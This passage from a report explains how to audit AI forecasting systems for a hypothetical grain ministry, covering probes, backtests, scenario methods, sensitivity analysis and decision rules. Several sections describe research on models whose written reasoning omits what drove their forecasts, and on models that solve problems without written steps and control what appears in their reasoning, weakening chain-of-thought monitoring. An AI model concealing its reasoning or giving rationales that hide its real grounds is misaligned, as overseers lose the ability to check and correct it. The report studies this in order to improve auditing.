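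But the Eternis probe was no better than the model's stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. With either method, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. On GLM-4.5-Air the probe did better, at 78% against 69%. So the Eternis model ranked its answers reasonably well, and its main error was stating probabilities that were too high. A statistical correction based on past results might fix that without access to activations, but the forecasting tests did not include one. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 12.5 points after correction, slightly better than the probe's 14.3.

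The removal and insertion tests covered only the 8-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models. A larger model's written reasoning might include more of what moved its forecast, or its forecast might depend even less on that reasoning. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in showing that activations are worth reading, and its software ran the experiments under human review.

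### Backtests and knowledge that the reasoning leaves out

A backtest is a test on events that have already happened. If the model's training data includes news of the outcome, the developer may instruct it to use only what people knew before a certain date. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether models can follow this instruction.

The researchers gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use no information from after 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The others resolved after all the training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups equally well, but they did much better on the first group. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage on average. It removed 91% for business questions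 but only 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics, which would include an export ban.

Another language model checked the written reasoning for references to later events and found none in about 98% of the texts. Human reviewers agreed with its verdict on 94% of a sample of 36. The three models with special training in reasoning made the fewest such references but had the largest remaining advantage on the older questions. Their Brier scores were 0.097 better on those questions, compared with 0.067 for the other six models.

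The older questions do not seem to have been much easier, since people on Metaculus found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. This is strong evidence that knowledge of the outcomes caused most of the gap, although Li and colleagues do not rule out some difference in difficulty.

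In one example, a Gemini model forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Its written reasoning described such ceasefires as relatively rare and gave a starting point of 10–20%. The final forecast was 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster might have reached 4% without knowing the outcome, so nobody can tell from this text whether leaked information about the outcome influenced the model's forecast. Such leaks can be detected only in the average over many questions.

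A company could show the grain ministry an impressive backtest on past export bans, with a sensible rationale for each forecast. The ministry should count only the questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, because the model may have learned the earlier outcomes in training. A forecast of a future ban can't have this problem, but the experiment shows that written reasoning can seem sound to a reviewer even when it omits the information that most influenced the forecast.

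### How much models can now work out without writing

Written reasoning is less useful as evidence if models no longer need it for hard problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, studies this as part of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

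One of its tests gives models mathematics problems and does not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a broader set of tasks and put the time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15–40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved almost all the tasks. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats such figures as a minimum, since a model may be capable of more hidden reasoning than the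 tests bring out.

OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that predicts text better can work out more without writing down its reasoning. Later training can also make models better at controlling what appears in their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly poor at this. AISI's more recent tests found improvement, although models still struggled to leave out specified content when their reasoning was tens of thousands of words long.

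These measurements show what models can do when instructed, but not how often they leave out important reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies. The difficulty of competition mathematics, measured in minutes, also doesn't translate directly into the difficulty of a forecast. Still, Sarfati and colleagues' model gained only 1.9 points of accuracy from its reasoning, which suggests that a small model could already do much of the work of forecasting without written steps.

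The written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than reading only its actions and outputs. Developers may also be able to train models to give more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output, which means that knowing the reasoning helps a reader predict the output. The training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, including in models whose reasoning had not deteriorated beforehand. In principle, though, a reader could predict the grain forecast perfectly from reasoning that simply stated "29%" in its first line, without learning how the model reached that figure.

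### Whether good reasons have to be the real ones

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: predicting what people will decide, writing a plausible rationale for the decision, and explaining the decision by identifying what caused it. A system can do the first two without the third, for example if one part predicts the choice and another writes a persuasive rationale for it.

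Wang is concerned with models' accounts of human decisions, and an export ban is one. Suppose the grain system predicts a ban and writes that the supplier's government wants to keep bread cheap before an election. If the ban comes, the forecast was right, but the government may have wanted to pressure one importing country. Wang would credit the system with an explanation only with evidence that separates the stated motive from the alternatives. Here, a government worried about bread prices would probably stop exports to all its customers, while one that wanted to pressure a single country might stop exports only to that country.

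A similar demand applies to the system's account of its own forecast. One test Wang suggests is to swap the outcome. The ministry could tell a second model that the forecast was 10% instead of 60% and ask for a rationale. If officials find the new rationale as convincing as the original, the original's persuasiveness gives them no reason to prefer 60%.

A good reply is that the ministry can check reasons on their merits, whatever produced them, just as a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how anyone found it. If the rationale cites a poor harvest and four earlier bans, an official can look up both, and they are equally good evidence whether or not they affected the model's calculation. Wang accepts part of this, saying that a rationale that helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision may count as an explanation for that purpose, but that its usefulness does not show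 that it describes what caused the decision.

The reply works best when the ministry uses the reasons to make its own forecast. The ministry can start from the base rate, check the harvest, choose its own multiplier and arrive at a number it can defend. Where the reasons came from then matters little. But unlike a proof, which contains everything needed for its conclusion, a rationale for a forecast can be one-sided even if every reason in it is true, because the writer can leave out reasons that would change the forecast.

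If the ministry instead adopts the system's forecast because the system has a good record, it needs to know what produced the forecast. Suppose the forecast follows a betting price, but the rationale discusses only the harvest. Officials could confirm every sentence about the harvest and still not know that the forecast may become unreliable if the betting site closes or a few large bets distort its price.

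Human analysts do not always know their own reasons either. Wang cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly altered. This is a reason to check the explanations of both analysts and models. Models are easier to check in one way, because a reviewer can remove an article from the model's input and run the forecast again, but cannot make an analyst forget the article.

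### What an auditor can establish

With a single output, an auditor can check the sources and the arithmetic and look for contradictions between the reasoning and the forecast. In the ceasefire example, the auditor could ask what lowered the forecast from 10–20% to 4%. But the auditor cannot tell from one output whether the stated reasons had any influence on the forecast.

The auditor may not have the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's interface returned only summaries, while Anthropic offered full text or summaries, with some models showing neither unless the user asked. A summary can leave out parts of the reasoning, and some summaries may be missing altogether. The Stack reported that in AISI's tests of Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, noted that Astra's full reasoning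 was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

Repeated runs let the auditor measure influence. The auditor removes a claim, runs the system again, and checks whether the rationale names the claims that moved the forecast most. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much the forecast varies by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* points at the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor needs about

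*n* = 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)²

runs with the claim and as many without it, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. If *s* is 4 points, as in the repeated runs of AuditForecast, a 5-point shift takes about ten runs each way. Testing five claims would need ten ordinary runs and fifty with a claim removed. At the $8 that Alexander's forecast about colds cost, the total would be $480, a small sum next to the cost of a grain reserve. Testing all 212 sources behind that forecast one by one would cost about $17,000.

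The auditor should remove claims rather than single documents. In the grain case, three documents repeated one harvest survey, so deleting any one of them might not change the forecast even if the survey was decisive. The collection of documents also has to stay fixed during the test, or the agent may search again and find a fourth article about the harvest. The test requires some cooperation from the company but no access to the model's activations. The result applies only to the question and the version of the system tested.

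An auditor with access to the model's activations can also train probes on them. A probe could give a better-calibrated probability, or show that the betting price is present in the activations when the model writes a rationale about drought. The auditor would need many resolved questions for training; the GLM probes learned from 3,945. Finding the price doesn't prove that the forecast depended on it. To test that, the auditor has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the forecast changes, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with tropical cyclones in GraphCast. On a closed commercial model, only the developer or an outside body given access by the developer can do this.

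## Why these futures and what would change them

Removing a claim and running the system again shows how that claim affected the forecast. This test doesn't help the ministry with futures the system never considered or with news that arrives after the forecast. Officials also need to know how the system chose its scenarios and which new facts would change its forecast.

### What should come with a set of scenarios

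Suppose the grain system returns four scenarios: a failed harvest followed by an export ban, an export tax before an election, a strike at the supplier's ports, and a war that closes the shipping route. All four may be sensible, but the ministry can't tell why the system chose them, or why none has two suppliers stopping exports at once. The system should report how it generated the set, which uncertainties it varied and which it held fixed, which combinations it discarded and why, and whether it rates some scenarios as more likely than others.

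The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes most of this. It describes five possible states of AI in 2030, which officials can use to test their policies. The office developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important and uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and eliminated the implausible or contradictory combinations, a technique called morphological analysis. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative.

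The 2026 edition keeps the broad method but adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. For example, "Slow Burn" scores 1 for AI capability and 4 for security. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and consider what would change. The office acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although this may not happen. A department worried about very capable AI in few hands may therefore have to write its own scenario. To check the selection more closely, a reader would need a list of the 19 combinations eliminated before the vote and the reason for each. An AI system could easily provide such a list.

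The office gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, though readers can mistakenly assume that each has a 20% chance. The scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The office also added one scenario, "Augmented Growth", to help balance risks and opportunities, so the mix of good and bad futures does not show how likely they are. Readers can also easily overestimate the chance of a detailed scenario. If it contains six independent details, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all six come true is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

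There is a reasonable case for leaving probabilities out. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out that there is little historical evidence about many AI risks and that AI systems change quickly. They suggest that governments make society less vulnerable instead of relying on estimates of likelihood. Scenarios suit that purpose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a plan for managing a fishery. Those who saw scenarios rather than forecasts chose more robust plans, meaning plans that do reasonably well in many different futures.

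But a ministry with a limited budget has to weigh the scenarios against one another. If the system gives no probabilities, officials will supply their own, probably without writing them down. The grain system could give probabilities for events with a long history, such as a poor harvest, and state that it has no good basis for estimating the probability of the war.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery starts from a policy and searches for the conditions in which it fails. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 2000s, and Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the method in a 2010 paper. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe three main steps, which in the grain case could go as follows:

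1. *Simulate many futures.* The ministry plans to store two months' supply of grain and to buy from other countries if its supplier stops exporting. An analyst builds a computer model of the grain supply and runs it 1,000 times. Each run uses different values for the supplier's harvest, the length of the ban, world prices, the capacity of the country's own ports and other uncertain inputs.
2. *Mark the failures.* The analyst counts a run as a failure if the country runs out of grain for more than a week. The plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 futures.
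3. *Search for a simple description of the failures.* An algorithm finds that many of them share two conditions: the harvest is at least 15% below average, and the ports can unload less than 250,000 tonnes a month. These conditions pick out 180 futures, of which 144 are failures.

Two measures show how good this description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that the conditions capture, and density is the share of the selected futures that are failures:

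coverage = 144/200 = 72%

density = 144/180 = 80%

In the resulting scenario, the supplier has a poor harvest and the country's ports can't handle enough replacement grain. This may be more useful to the ministry than a vivid story about drought, because the ministry can improve its own ports. The explanation should also mention the 56 failures that these conditions miss. They make up 7% of the other 820 futures, so good ports and a normal harvest would not make the plan safe.

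The most common search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with all 1,000 futures and tries removing different thin slices, such as the tenth with the best harvests or the tenth with the lowest world prices. It makes the cut that most improves the result, then repeats the process. At the end it tests whether putting any slices back would help. Every cut produces a candidate description, and the analyst chooses among them.

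| Conditions | Futures selected | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest at least 5% below average, low port capacity | 300 | 180 | 90% | 60% |
| Harvest at least 15% below average, low port capacity | 180 | 144 | 72% | 80% |
| The same, and a ban of at least four months | 110 | 104 | 52% | 95% |

In this invented example, the looser harvest condition captures 36 more failures, but it also selects 120 futures in which the plan works. Adding a third condition, on the length of the ban, makes failure nearly certain in the selected futures, but it misses almost half of all failures and gives officials more to remember. A ministry that wants an early warning would choose high coverage, but high density matters more if each warning leads to an expensive response.

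*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench, shows the same trade-off in Bryant and Lempert's data. They simulated 882 futures with nine uncertain inputs, mostly about energy from plant matter, and marked 89 as cases of interest. A description with six conditions had a density of 100% but covered only 51% of the cases. With four conditions, density was 77% and coverage 75%. With three, density was 72% and coverage 76%. The three-condition description is easy to put into words: plant matter is scarce, the backup supply is expensive, and demand barely responds to price. The algorithm found no acceptable description of the 21 cases it leaves out.

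An algorithm that tries many cuts will sometimes find a condition that seems to matter only by chance. Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* lists two checks. The analyst can repeat the search on random parts of the data to see whether it finds the same conditions, and can estimate how likely each condition is to have arisen by chance. In the tutorial, these checks gave conflicting results for the fourth condition, the cost of fuel from plant fibre. It came up in nine of ten repeated searches, but the estimated likelihood of a chance result was 16%, so the tutorial dropped it. Another analyst could reasonably have kept it, so an explanation should report such choices.

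There is no agreed measure of simplicity, but analysts usually count the conditions and the separate regions they describe. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four regions with two or three uncertainties each. Decision trees, which split the futures repeatedly, often achieve better coverage and density than PRIM. But they can need so many regions that the result is hard to follow, and *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy. Ter Horst and colleagues also tested a kind of tree whose conditions combine several inputs, as in 0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk ≤ 2.5. Few ministers would find such a condition helpful, and the method did not outperform the established ones.

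The analyst chose the 1,000 futures to cover a wide range of possibilities, not to match their likelihood. A density of 80% therefore does not mean that the plan has an 80% chance of failing if the conditions occur, and the 200 failures do not mean a 20% chance overall. To estimate the chance of failure, the ministry needs a forecast of the conditions. If a poor harvest and low port capacity have a 10% chance of occurring together, and the simulated futures are otherwise representative, the chance of failure is about 14% (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.07). The method also cannot find a failure that the model leaves out. If the model has no railways, no simulated future will include a rail strike that strands grain at the port.

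### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write a scenario without running a simulation. In a 2025 survey of 167 foresight experts by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, 63% used AI to develop scenarios, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*.

When AI-written scenarios are well written, readers can miss how narrow their ideas are. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared scenarios written by people with those from three early models, given prompts such as "Write a future scenario on ecology in Europe in 2030". GPT-3.5 had a limited vocabulary and often left its scenarios incomplete, but experts still rated them as more human-like than those written by people. Newer models write far better, so someone who reads only one scenario may find it even harder to notice the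 faults in the whole set.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of range. In it, AI agents worked through a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants ask what would happen if an event occurred, then ask the same about each answer. The agents considered four uses of AI, including a companion chatbot, a "griefbot" and an app for ordering one's own death. For each use, 30 runs produced 86–110 consequences, which the researchers reduced to 27–47 distinct risks.

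The researchers also ran the exercise with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask for AI suggestions. These participants named 13–33 risks per use. For some uses, only 24% of the risks they named were systemic, meaning that they could spread widely through society. The agents' risks were more often systemic, but specialists judged the experts' risks more likely. Seven leaders in the field reviewed 85 of the agents' risks and thought of 19 new ones. The agents broadened the range of risks considered but missed some, and the comparison does not show whether people given 30 attempts would have done as well.

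Using several agents does not guarantee several points of view. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared group discussions simulated by language models with human ones. The simulated speakers agreed with and praised one another more, their remarks were more alike, and their views converged. Keywords from the first remark also had more influence on the rest of the conversation. A simulated panel on grain may therefore spend most of its time on drought if the first speaker mentions it. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used language models in place of the experts in a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel answers in several rounds. The paper lists sensitivity to initial conditions among the method's limits.

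Models can also be biased towards certain kinds of future. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that gpt-4o-mini's stories about different countries were much alike and tended to end in stability. Fiction from a small model is weak evidence about policy scenarios, but a bias towards stability would be a serious fault in a tool meant to prepare governments for change. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that all 16 models it tested treated good and bad outcomes differently when judging probabilities. Fourteen leaned towards optimism, and only Anthropic's most advanced models leaned towards pessimism. If a ministry asks two companies for grain scenarios, one set could be gloomier only because the companies' models have different biases.

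The ministry can test a system's range by asking for scenarios many times, in different wordings, and counting the distinct ones. Suppose one batch contains 12 distinct scenarios and a second contains 10, of which 8 were also in the first. If the system were equally likely to produce each scenario, it would have about 12 × 10/8 = 15 in all, and the ministry would have seen 14 of them. Since some scenarios are harder to produce than others, 15 is probably too low. The estimate also covers only the scenarios this system can produce, and there may be possible futures that it would not produce under any wording.

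The prompts shape the scenarios an AI produces, so they are part of the explanation. An OECD guide to producing scenarios with AI prints each prompt with the reason for it. It advises users to disclose their use of AI, check for bias, and correct each answer before sending the next prompt. Those corrections also shape the scenarios, so the explanation should include a record of them.

A stricter approach is to have a program generate the scenarios from written rules. In *Polyscene* (2026), by Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, an analyst lists the actors, the events that could happen, and what each event requires and changes. The program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. Rules can also apply to a whole sequence of events. In an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo can stay in force only while the oil producers are united.

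Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. With at most five events, it produced eight scenarios. Across them, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and the scenarios included all three. Five pairs chosen at random would have included all three 2% of the time. However, the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had begun, so they may have chosen rules that happened to fit. In a test on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. When a scenario is missing, a reader can look for the reason in the rules or the limit on events, which they can't do with a language model's story.

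### Sensitivity analysis

For a single forecast, the nearest equivalent to a set of scenarios is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the forecast changes when its inputs take other reasonable values. The table shows one for the 29% forecast of an outright grain export ban, with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Value used | Other reasonable values | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 5% to 20% | 16% to 47% |
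| Multiplier for the poor harvest | 3 | 2 to 4 | 21% to 35% |
| Multiplier for rising prices | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 21% to 35% |
| Multiplier for the trade agreement | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 20% to 33% |

The base rate matters most, so the ministry should spend its next hour of research on how to count past bans rather than on another article about the harvest. But the table makes the forecast look more certain than it is, because several inputs could be wrong in the same direction. The forecast is 5% with all four inputs at their lowest values and 67% with all four at their highest. Those extremes are unlikely, so the analyst could give a better summary by drawing all the inputs at random a few thousand times and reporting the range that contains, say, 80% of the results. The harvest and price multipliers should be drawn together, since both depend on how much grain the supplier has.

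An agent that writes only prose has no multipliers to change, so the analyst has to edit the facts in its documents and rerun it.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the facts that would move an output past a threshold. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if the applicant's debts had been £2,000 lower. Suppose the grain ministry has decided to build a reserve if the chance of a ban is at least 25%. At 29%, the odds are 0.4, and they would have to fall below 0.33. Any of these changes would be enough:

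- The supplier's domestic grain prices stop rising, which takes the forecast to 21%.
- A revised estimate shows that the harvest was average after all, which takes it to 12%.
- The supplier signs a stronger trade agreement, with a multiplier of 0.6 instead of 0.8, which takes it to 23%.

The agreement requires the smallest change in the odds, but a different change might be smallest by another measure, such as time. A revised harvest estimate could arrive next week, while renegotiating a treaty may take a year. The changes must also be compatible with the other conditions. For example, prices are unlikely to stop rising while grain stays scarce.

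Banks' customers often want to know what they can do differently. Of the three changes here, the ministry can influence only the agreement, and the calculation does not prove that signing one would prevent a ban. The supplier may sign such agreements only when it has plenty of grain, so an agreement could predict that a ban is less likely without helping to prevent one. This difference becomes important when the system recommends a policy.

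A system's account of how a different fact would change its forecast may be inaccurate, so the ministry should rerun the system with that fact changed. If the forecasts vary between runs as much as AuditForecast's did, the ministry will need about seven runs with the original fact and seven with the changed one to reliably detect a fall from 29% to 23%.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that should change the forecast. Assumption-based planning, a method from the 1990s that helped the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War, uses signposts to show when one of a plan's assumptions is failing. For a forecast, a useful signpost has a date, a source that will settle whether the event happened, and a new probability for each result:

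> If the supplier's official gazette publishes an order by 31 January 2027 that requires grain exporters to register their shipments, the forecast probability of a ban rises from 29% to 67%. Otherwise, it falls to 18%.

These numbers follow from the system's estimates that such an order would appear by then in 50% of the cases that end in a ban and in 10% of the others. An order multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and its absence multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The chance of an order is 0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.1 = 22%, and the two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 29%. A list of signposts with only alarming events is incomplete, because the forecast should also fall when those events don't happen.

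The passing of time can also be a signpost. If the risk of a ban is spread evenly over the six months, three months without a ban or any other news should lower the forecast for the rest of the period from 29% to about 15%. If a system still gives 29% at the end of March, either it has found new evidence or it has not adjusted the forecast for the time that has passed.

Scenarios can have signposts as well. In the British set, "Slow Burn" has AI progress slowing after 2028, while in "Take-Off" the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Officials could turn these statements into dated tests and check which scenario is closest to what is happening. They would have to specify the tests themselves, since two people could easily disagree about whether progress had slowed.

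Signposts let a later reader check whether the system updated as it said it would. Suppose the supplier publishes the registration order on 20 January, and the next day the system raises its forecast to 41% instead of the 67% it had said it would. The odds are then about 0.7 instead of 2. To justify the difference, the system would need other new evidence with a combined multiplier of about 0.35, such as news that the supplier's government has bought a lot of grain abroad. The reader can judge whether any such evidence in the rationale deserves that much weight. If the rationale includes none, the reader has less reason to trust the system's other signposts.

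This check works only if someone saved the original signposts with their date, because a system asked in February what it would have done in January can produce an answer that fits. The reader also needs to know whether the company replaced the model in between. If it did, running the new version on the December documents will show how much of the change came from the model and how much from the news.

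A reader who has many of a system's forecasts can check the size of its updates even without signposts. The reader squares each change in a forecast, including the final step to 1 or 0 when the question is settled, and adds up the squares. If the system's probabilities are right at every stage, this sum will average *p*(1 − *p*) over many questions that started at probability *p*, or 0.21 for forecasts that start at 29%. A much larger average means the system overreacts to news and later reverses itself. A much smaller one means it moves too slowly, so one rise tends to predict the next. But a calibrated system that ignored all news until the outcome was known would also average 0.21, so this test cannot replace named signposts.

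## From a forecast to a recommended policy

A system could keep its forecast of an export ban perfectly up to date and still give the ministry bad advice about the grain reserve. To recommend a policy, it needs several things that the forecast does not supply:

- options, such as building the reserve, paying a second supplier to stand ready, or doing nothing
- the effect of each option
- objectives, such as saving public money and keeping people fed, with a weight for each
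- a rule for choosing, such as taking the option with the lowest expected cost

An explanation that covers only the forecast leaves all of these out.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an outright ban would cost the ministry $200 million without a reserve, mostly for emergency imports at high prices, and $50 million with one. The reserve costs $40 million whether or not a ban happens. If the chance of a ban is *p*, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 200*p* without the reserve and 40 + 50*p* with it.

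| Chance of a ban | Expected cost without the reserve | Expected cost with the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | $57 million | $54 million |
| 21% | $42 million | $51 million |

The two probabilities (28.6% and 21.1% before rounding) differ only in whether rising grain prices count as evidence separate from the poor harvest, and that choice reverses the advice.

The options cost the same when 200*p* = 40 + 50*p*, which gives *p* = 40/150, or 27%. An official who knows this break-even probability only has to judge whether the chance of a ban is above or below 27%, not whether 29% is exactly right. A wrong choice also costs less when the true chance is close to the break-even point. If the true chance is 21% and the ministry builds the reserve anyway, it loses about $8 million on average. If the true chance is 47%, the figure from counting only the last ten years of bans, and the ministry does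 nothing, it loses about $31 million.

The estimated effect of the reserve matters as much as the forecast. If some of the grain spoiled and a ban still cost $100 million as a result, the break-even probability would rise to 40%, and the reserve would no longer be worth building at a 29% probability of a ban.

Minimising the expected cost makes sense for a government that takes many decisions of this size, but other rules for choosing a policy can make the forecast irrelevant. A minister who cares only about the worst case would compare a loss of $200 million without the reserve with $90 million with it, and would build the reserve even if the chance of a ban were 1%.

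### Adding a second objective

So far the ministry has counted only its own spending. Suppose a ban would also leave 100,000 households short of bread without a reserve and 20,000 with one. At a 21% chance of a ban, the reserve costs $8.4 million more on average and spares about 16,800 households from a shortage. The reserve is the better choice only if the ministry would pay more than $500 to spare one household.

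| Value of sparing one household | Break-even probability of a ban |
|---|---|
| $0 | 27% |
| $500 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 17% |
| $2,000 | 13% |

Data on harvests and prices cannot determine which row to use. If the system picks a row without reporting which one, the ministry adopts a value judgement that no official made. The explanation should therefore state the weights behind the recommendation and the points at which the advice would change. For example, it could recommend building the reserve if the chance of a ban is above 27%, or above 17% if sparing a household is worth $1,000.

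### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else is observed. The ministry might ask how likely a ban is if the supplier has signed a trade agreement, and read the answer as the effect of signing one. The following invented record covers 200 six-month periods in several exporting countries.

| Harvest | Bans with an agreement | Bans without an agreement |
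|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Poor | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 16 of 100 (16%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

In this example, a forecaster who knows only whether an exporter has signed an agreement should put the chance of an export ban at 16% if it has and 34% if it hasn't. But the agreements have no effect on bans. With or without one, the chance of a ban is 10% after a good harvest and 40% after a poor one. Bans are less common with an agreement because exporters sign mostly when they have plenty of grain, which also makes bans unlikely. The harvest is a confounder, a factor that influences both the policy and the outcome.

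Here an analyst can remove the confounding by comparing half-years with similar harvests. That would not work if exporters based their decisions on secret estimates of their stocks. Confounding can also make a useful policy look harmful. Governments tend to build reserves when they expect trouble, so reserves may often precede shortages.

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, found this problem in models that forecast shop sales. Retailers may discount more deeply when they expect strong demand, so low prices coincide with high sales partly for reasons unrelated to price. In their simplest example, a model trained on such data learns the price effect

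*β* − *δ* × Var(*ξ*)/Var(log price)

where *β* is the true effect, *ξ* is the hidden demand, and *δ* is how strongly retailers cut prices in response to it. With *δ* = 0.3 and a variance ratio of 2, a 1% price rise that really lowers sales by 2% appears to lower them by 2.6%. More data from the same retailers will not correct this.

On real sales of breakfast cereals, the most accurate forecaster predicted in only 84% of cases that a 10% price rise would reduce sales. A method designed to estimate causal effects forecast less accurately but predicted a fall in every case. In simulations where the true effect was known, extra data generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted effect of price. One way of supplying the extra data made several models better at forecasting but worse at predicting that effect. A ministry that chose its adviser by Brier score alone could similarly end up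 with one that forecasts well but predicts the effects of policies poorly.

*When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) sets out conditions under which the difference between two forecasts, one for each action, equals the action's effect. The simplest way to rule out confounding is to choose the action at random. If that is impossible, an analyst can compare cases that match on every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but has to argue that the list of factors is complete. A third approach uses an instrument, which is something that shifts the policy, is unrelated to the hidden factors, and affects the outcome only through the policy. For example, if exporters renew trade agreements on dates fixed ten years ahead, those dates might be a suitable instrument. If bans are just as common after the renewal dates as before, the agreements probably don't prevent bans.

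The grain system's explanation should therefore identify which of its figures are estimates of a policy's effect and what evidence supports each one. One such estimate is that a reserve cuts the cost of a ban from $200 million to $50 million, and the forecast's track record does not support it.

### Why this option rather than that one

An official who doubts the advice will usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why not A (instead of B)?" (*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, 2024), where B is the system's proposal and A, called the foil, is the user's.

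The method is well developed in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering parcels with a fleet of vans. The program works from a written model of what each action requires, changes and costs. When the user asks why the plan doesn't use a particular van, the program makes using that van a requirement and plans again. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes the answer as showing that the alternative either misses a goal or is worse in some respect. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), the answer lists the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost.

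Suppose the grain system recommends the reserve when the chance of a ban is 29%, and an official asks why the ministry should not instead pay a second supplier $15 million to guarantee deliveries. With that contract, a ban would cost $110 million and leave 60,000 households short of bread. Replacing the purchase and storage of grain with the contract would lower the expected cost from $54 million to $46 million, but leave about 11,400 more households short on average. The reserve is therefore the better choice only if sparing a household from shortage is worth more than about $690. The original explanation compared the reserve with doing nothing, so it did not show this tradeoff.

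*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls contrastive explanation simpler than a full causal analysis, because the user needs to follow only the differences between two plans. But any mistake in the planning model, such as a wrong estimate of what the reserve would do, also affects the comparison. A language model may have no planning model at all. It can write a persuasive paragraph against the contract without calculating the contract's cost, so the ministry should ask for the calculation for both options.

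### Systems that have proposed policies

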